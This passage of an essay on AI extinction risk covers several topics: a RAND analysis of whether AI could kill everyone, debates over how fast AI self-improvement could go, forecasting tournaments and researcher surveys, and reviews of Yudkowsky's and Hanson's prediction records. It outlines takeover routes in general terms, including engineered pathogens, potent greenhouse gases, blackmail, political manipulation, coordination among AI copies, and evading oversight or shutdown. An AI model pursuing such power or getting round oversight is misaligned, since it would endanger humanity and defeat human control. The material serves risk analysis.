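Marcus complains that nobody has properly explained how a superintelligence would annihilate humanity, even one that wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged. He says that the people issuing the warnings keep underestimating humanity, and that they imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about how wars work. He praises Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of the extinction weak. His advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post from 2025, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

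In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he worked on at RAND, an institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer, a physical scientist, and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that AI would not be a conclusive extinction threat in any scenario, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

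An AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons alone. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the darkened skies. Disease comes closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand would be enough to revive the species, so a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave that few. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost that lethal. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off.

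The third threat was climate change. Carbon dioxide alone would not cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make far more potent greenhouse gases, which persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

A team that expected to find no route to extinction found two that it couldn't rule out. Both would be immensely hard to carry out, and neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Each of these requirements gives people a chance to stop it. The results support Marcus on how difficult causing extinction would be, but they don't support treating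 it as impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different way that people would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that the most likely outcome is that AI uses up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some other goal and wipes out humanity in the process. Such an AI would not need to aim for extinction, just as a company can flood a valley to build a dam without aiming to kill the beetles there. It also would not have to hunt down isolated communities if it was making the whole planet uninhabitable.

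This answers Marcus's question about motive but makes his question about means harder to answer. An AI that can consume the Earth must already control industry on a planetary scale and run it without human workers. Anyone who accepts that an AI could have that much power will find extinction easy to believe. Marcus doesn't accept it, so the dispute is still about how an AI would acquire that power.

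His objection also matters more for forecasts of extinction than for those that count permanent loss of human control as doom. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI permanently escapes human control. If everyone dies in 95% of those cases, the risk of extinction is 9.5%, and if everyone dies in 20% of them, it is 2%. A p(doom) that includes permanent loss of control would be 10% either way. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, AI safety advocates themselves argue about whether extinction would follow a takeover, though they widely agree that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to.

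People could also supply the motive. An economist told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he still thought an independent superintelligence was very unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are hard to kill off entirely. But he had become more worried about AI that follows orders, because some people are malicious and engineered plagues are possible. He worried about collapse as well as extinction, and the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people does not make collapse much less likely.

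The AI progress of 2026 has done little to weaken this objection. Better AI may make pathogens easier to design, but it hasn't made remote communities less isolated.

### From ability to power

Many forecasters expect AI to become extremely powerful very quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this expectation into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Each claim is about speed as well as direction, so a critic can agree with the forecasters about the direction and still think they are badly wrong about the speed.

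In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) disputes the second claim. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and computers need energy and materials and eventually run into physical limits. Enormous increases in computing power have also often produced only steady, modest gains in performance. For these reasons, he thinks anyone who predicts runaway growth needs unusually good evidence.

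The dispute depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. In a simple model, each improvement doubles the amount of research AI can do in a given time, but the next improvement requires k times as much research as the last. Each improvement therefore takes k ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.5, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If k is 3, each takes 1.5 times as long, so the sixth takes more than seven times as long as the first and the intelligence explosion fizzles out.

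On this model, the chip industry supports Thorstad's case less than it seems to. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about twenty doublings, or only about 15% per doubling, so k was roughly 1.15. If twice as many transistors meant twice as much AI research, ideas would be getting harder to find far too slowly to prevent an explosion. His case therefore depends mainly on his other points, that twice the computing power doesn't produce twice the research and that some of the work can't be sped up.

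If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as ever, the project would finish in a tenth of the time, and no further improvement in AI could speed it up. That limit would rule out an endless intelligence explosion, but a decade of progress would still fit into a year, which is fast enough for most of the alarming forecasts. Thorstad disputes the prospect of a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human, but an AI might be dangerous well before it reached that level.

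Other critics deny that the feedback loop has begun to matter. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls self-improving AI a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it would take many more key inventions, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. But self-improving AI has become harder to dismiss in 2026. By Anthropic's own estimate, which relies on ratings from its models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Newport may be right that superintelligence needs inventions nobody has made yet, but AI is now helping to look for them.

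Narayanan accepts that Anthropic's figures are informative but denies that they point to an intelligence explosion. The highest level of automation on the company's chart, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He draws a comparison with software engineering, where many people had expected a year earlier that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have more or less reached that point, he says, but they ship software moderately faster, still need engineers, and have not clearly made things better for users.

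He expects research to go the same way. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI and do the work that is still hard to specify. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas. The comparison with software is reasonable but not conclusive, because an AI company can use a better training method the day it finds one, while software companies have to wait for customers to want what they make.

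In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against Williams's third claim, that the world would change soon after superintelligence arrived. They compare AI with electricity because people and organisations need time to learn how to use a new technology, and high stakes make adoption even slower. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

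Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them.

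They also doubt that AI research is close to automation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which it has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results outright. This is better evidence than an analogy with electricity, but it may not hold for newer models, because the evaluation organisation METR found in the same month that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which should show whether the gap closes.

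The delays that the normal-technology view describes apply mainly to people who follow the rules. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but someone with a stolen password can use it the same day. Carlsmith lists ways an AI could gain power without anyone's approval, such as paying or blackmailing people, manipulating politics, and coordinating with copies of itself. The normal-technology view therefore gives strong reasons to expect AI to cure diseases and replace office workers more slowly than its makers predict, but weaker reasons to expect a hostile AI to be slow.

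Some delays would also hold up a hostile AI. Carlsmith notes that developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which faster thinking wouldn't speed up much. A speaker in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* gives the standard answer, that 10,000 naked humans on the savanna, starting with their bare hands, would work their way up to nuclear weapons. Our ancestors' intelligence did lead to nuclear weapons, but it took tens of thousands of years, and no more powerful species was trying to stop them. An AI would start with the internet and existing factories, but people would notice at least some of what it did.

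Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. This is strong evidence against a takeover by today's systems, which almost nobody forecasts. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because companies are deliberately improving long-range planning to sell more useful agents.

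Narayanan's confidence depends on people staying involved. He calls the human bottleneck a good thing because each time a person has to step in, they have a chance to catch a mistake. He thinks this protection could fail if a company let AI build its successors without human involvement. He would rather governments regulate that process than try to define superintelligence. His objection to the alarming forecasts is therefore partly a prediction about what AI companies will choose to do, and a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to remove human checks that slow it down.

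## What have forecasting tournaments and expert surveys found?

If AI experts predicted the technology's future better than other people do, readers could rely on them to judge how dangerous it will be. Researchers have tested whether experts predict better by comparing the forecasts of people with different credentials and, where the outcomes are known, checking who was right.

In an early comparison, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and of older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

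Readers therefore had little reason to prefer a professor's date to anyone else's. But most of the dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala could not say who would be more accurate. Someone who made the usual prediction in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, which many forecasters now think is about right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The superforecasters had earned that title in earlier tournaments, mostly by predicting political and economic events no more than two years ahead.

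Over four stages, participants made forecasts and then revised them in teams, writing down their reasons. The Institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. For the long-range forecasts, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates for all causes together. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, break down the estimates of extinction from AI:

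| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though the wide intervals mean the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Every group's median is far below Irving's 50%. But even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about a 1 in 260 chance that everyone dies. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

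Knowledge of AI probably explains little of the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. Experts on nuclear weapons and disease have no special knowledge of AI, yet their median estimate was five times the superforecasters' and close to that of the AI experts. Social circles may matter more. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some participants may have been more inclined to expect disaster.

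The superforecasters' low figure depended partly on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. At the end of the tournament, their median chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world as much, by 2070 was 13%. When they had to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. Someone who expects such AI much sooner therefore can't adopt the 0.38% without contradicting their own timeline.

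The groups still disagreed after months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

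The second finding suggests that alarmed forecasters misjudge how widely others share their views. The first is harder to interpret, because anyone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones after that. The sceptics, like the alarmed forecasters, did not change their views.

The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working in teams of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

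The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The Institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The two sides also looked for questions that would make their dispute testable because the answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

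### Who was right about the first 38 questions?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, and climate technology.

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public, who had neither expertise nor a forecasting record, did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this difference may come from effort, since tournament participants worked on their forecasts for months.

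Individual forecasters with either credential did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the result weakens Recht's complaint that forecasters of doom merely assume growth will continue, since extending the trend was hard to beat over three years. Three years of results are little guide to whether that method works over thirty.

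Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. One was gold-level performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had also made forecasts about.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
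| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row is a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But the Institute singled out these outcomes as surprises, so the forecasters may have done better on AI as a whole than these scores suggest.

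The experts did better than the superforecasters. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' probabilities by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Treating them as independent would overstate the experts' advantage, putting the ratio at about 65 to 1.

They also don't prove that the experts understood AI better. Experts expected more than superforecasters from climate technology too, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.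 Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology in their field, and in AI this happened to be right.

The Institute found that people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their long-run estimates of extinction risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that alarmed forecasters are bad at forecasting, or that the most accurate people agree with them. But 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which could hide a modest relationship.

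More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide readership, will say by 2030 that AGI exists.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and the answers depended heavily on how they asked the question. When they asked for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey researcher Katja Grace answers criticisms of her own work, describes a version that first showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Respondents then answered in the form "1 in X", and the median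 was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

The organisers had changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so nobody knows which change mattered more. The lower figure isn't obviously better. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is already about 1 in 1.3 million, though some people might survive it. Most respondents probably had no number in mind before they saw the question, and picked one that sounded small on the scale in front of them.

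If AI researchers do the same, the figures in surveys of researchers are nearly meaningless. Grace doubts that they do. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole percentage should write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also answer 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule chance. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, which suggests that more thought doesn't greatly lower their estimates.

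These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but they don't show how much smaller. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that experts could be far less suggestible than the public and still lower their estimates ten-thousandfold. Tournament participants may also have been anchored, because their background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The obvious way to measure the effect among AI researchers is to give them the "1 in X" version. When Grace wrote her reply, she knew of only one study that had found the effect.

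### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after AI that could do most human jobs. Grace has since run much larger surveys. In October 2023 she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered.

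Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the general question, 5% for the next 100 years, and 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. As a group judgement, the 10% is inconsistent with the 5% for the general question, because a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one question. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

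Wording affected the researchers' timelines even more. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they put the 50% date at 2116. They also gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked in what year it would reach a given probability. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 34 years away under the first method and 17 under the second.

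Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out half of the question. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and says the researchers she has heard from often worry more about other outcomes. Respondents also didn't agree on 5%, since between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave 10% or more.

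Only about 15% of the researchers Grace contacted took part, so worried people might have been more likely to answer. She tried to prevent this by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists probably didn't produce the result. But this also means that the 5% doesn't depend on having studied the question, and most of these AI researchers are not experts in AI catastrophe.

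In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can believe that and still give a 5% chance of disaster, but it is a reason not to cite the survey as a professional endorsement of the alarming forecasts.

Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event, using a question adapted from Grace's. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers', but they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and answered more than two years after the researchers did. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 64% of computational linguists rejected even the claim that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad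 as an all-out nuclear war.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, which Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured a slowdown or a stop. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Researchers may have become more worried, but the surveys had different questions and respondents.

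### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Institute also asks members of the public the same questions.

The Institute had asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Its first report mistakenly presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%. Critics spotted the mistake, and the Institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

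One of the early questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of very hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave it about 30% or less and another quarter about 81% or more. AI helped to prove one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The median forecast was above 50%, but 60% by 2040 amounts to only about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, and few of the experts can have expected a solution so soon.

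The panel's timelines have become shorter, especially those of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. The median superforecaster put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it by 2047. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The new definition of AGI differs in covering only non-physical work, but that is unlikely to account for the whole change.

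Superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts do, the reverse of 2022. The median expert predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Both dates may be too late. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a model could complete tasks of just over three hours at that success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR found that the length of task AI can complete half the time was doubling every 3.6 months. If the length it can complete 80% of the time grew as fast, it would have passed eight hours about five months after the earlier report, by the autumn of 2026.

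The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest figures on catastrophe, based on the panel's answers in May and June. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures were 5% and 10%.

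The fivefold difference confirms that much of the disagreement about risk is about timelines, but timelines don't explain all of it. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance to a disaster by 2050 that most of humanity might survive. That is less than half the probability Hubinger gives to extinction by 2036.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public gave only 35%, so on this question the people with credentials were more alarmed than the public. Some panellists said they kept their estimates of catastrophe low partly because they expected such events to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast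 Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next round, in which the panel considered the benefits. The panel's forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

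## How good are the records of Yudkowsky and of the sceptics?

Tournaments compare groups of forecasters, but people arguing about AI risk mostly cite individuals, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has published predictions about dangerous technology since the late 1990s, so critics have many to check.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed some of those predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He wrote most of it after Yudkowsky published an essay that frightened many readers by treating human extinction as almost certain. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high.

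### Nanotechnology by 2010, superhuman AI by 2020

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and was virtually certain that people would misuse it. He believed humanity's way out was to build superintelligence first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first set out to build advanced AI itself.

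The date was clearly wrong, since nobody had built such machines by 2010 and nobody has since. Other enthusiasts were making similar guesses, though. Yudkowsky believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, was then predicting 2013. The rest of the forecast, that nanotechnology would kill everyone unless superintelligence came first, remains untested because the technology doesn't exist.

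Yudkowsky also expected his own small team to build superhuman AI. In 2001 the team's best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though it said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The team was designing a programming language for the job, Flare, which it said would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought that a new theory of his might let a handful of brilliant people succeed. The forecast was another clear miss, even by its latest date of 2020, and Garfinkel sees little sign that the team's work helped anyone else build AI.

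On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Those forecasts are still part of his record, but if he learned from them, that would be a reason to expect his later ones to be better. Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. That wasn't quite fair, because in a dialogue published in 2021 Yudkowsky made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015, and admitted that the futurist hadn't yet learned to attach probabilities to his forecasts.

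One commenter compared quoting the 1999 essay to digging up someone's schoolwork. Garfinkel replied, in reflections he later posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that very few people of that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He added that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. Both points are right, but Yudkowsky is now 47, and what he believed at twenty is weak evidence of how he forecasts today.

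### The debate with Robin Hanson

Garfinkel's next example comes from a long argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, an event he called "FOOM". Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with no single system far ahead of the rest.

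Garfinkel dates the debate to 2008, but the phrase he quotes from it, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from the 2011 event. Yudkowsky pictured a small team that gains some deep insights, works on them in a basement, and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights. He also thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's, and that a 1996 one might be enough.

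Garfinkel overstates the case, as his own footnote shows, when he adds that Yudkowsky found it at least plausible for economic output to grow by a factor of 10²⁰ within little more than a week. Hanson had raised the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, once an AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of slower progress first. His position was extreme, but it had always allowed for a slower takeoff. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument.

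In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn tried to avoid cherry-picking by going through the whole debate, which runs to more than 700 pages. For each prediction, 1a3orn considered whether a reader who believed Yudkowsky or one who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
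| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI projects easily build on one another's work? | Mostly not | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Does powerful AI need enormous computing power? | No, good algorithms matter far more | It matters a great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Much less than Hanson thinks | Yes | Unclear |

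The answer to the last question is unclear because each man can cite a famous system as evidence. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, whereas language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

1a3orn puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but thinks a case could be made for anything from a tie to a clear Hanson win. Some commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged Yudkowsky more favourably. One pointed out that companies mostly train new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Another thought Yudkowsky clearly deserved credit on how general AI would be and how soon it would come, and Hanson just as clearly on the importance of computing power and huge investment.

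Yudkowsky's forecast that powerful AI would emerge from a basement looks wrong in late 2026, since the best AI comes from large companies with vast computing clusters. Whether it will emerge suddenly is still in dispute. If automated research sets off an intelligence explosion at one of those companies, he will have been right about the speed.

Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power also matters to the present argument. An AI that needs a lot of hardware has to buy, steal or build more before it can grow, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. Large clusters are also easier for governments to find and shut down than a computer in a basement. 1a3orn suspects Yudkowsky has partly changed his mind, because he now wants an international ban on such clusters, and a ban would do little good if only algorithms mattered.

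Hanson told the audience in 2011 that the scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody ought to be working on it. "Our dispute is more about the chance of this scenario," he said.

### Arguments that seemed close to decisive

Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to justify such a figure. Those arguments usually assumed a sudden takeoff that would give one AI the chance to seize power, a premise many researchers no longer find convincing.

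Garfinkel makes a similar complaint about an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky gave in 2016, which relied on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will act as if they were maximising a single measure of value. They are meant to show that advanced AI will pursue its goals in the same single-minded way. He agrees with critics, including the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that the theorem is little or no guide to how real systems will behave.

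These readings are disputed, because no event can show that someone was too confident in an argument. An argument with gaps can still have a true conclusion. Yudkowsky's defenders say that the danger never depended on whether a takeoff lasted a week or four years, and his remark about two years supports them. Using such cases to judge his reliability is also somewhat circular. Readers will think he was overconfident if they find the arguments weak and right early if they find them strong, so they learn nothing new about him.

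### Picking the examples

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". He said that a fuller review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky, that he hadn't fully read some of the documents, and that there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but he thought it fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions.

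In later comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he explained how he chose his examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists, and had come away thinking that at every stage some dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, realised he couldn't show they were representative, and labelled them cherry-picked because he didn't want to spend time on a full count. He conceded that the post hadn't properly supported its conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and said he might drop the example about coherence. He still believed the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

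The label is honest, but it doesn't make the sample any better. Anyone who forecasts often will produce enough misses to fill a post like Garfinkel's. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. About half came true, but a reader couldn't learn that from five misses chosen by a critic or five hits chosen by an admirer.

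Poor records are also common among people who predict technology. Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, and recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that the futurists were generally wrong in both their reasoning and their results. One of Garfinkel's critics argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, because most people avoid embarrassing misses by never predicting anything big.

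Yudkowsky's most important success is that he took dangerous AI seriously about twenty years before the 2023 statement on extinction. He first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and came to this view gradually. Another commenter called him the best person in the world to listen to on the subject between about 2004 and 2014. This success shows that he was good at spotting a question that would matter, but not that he knew the answer. In his later comments, Garfinkel points out that people can be early to a belief because they are too confident and adopt it before the evidence justifies it.

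### Olympiad gold by 2025

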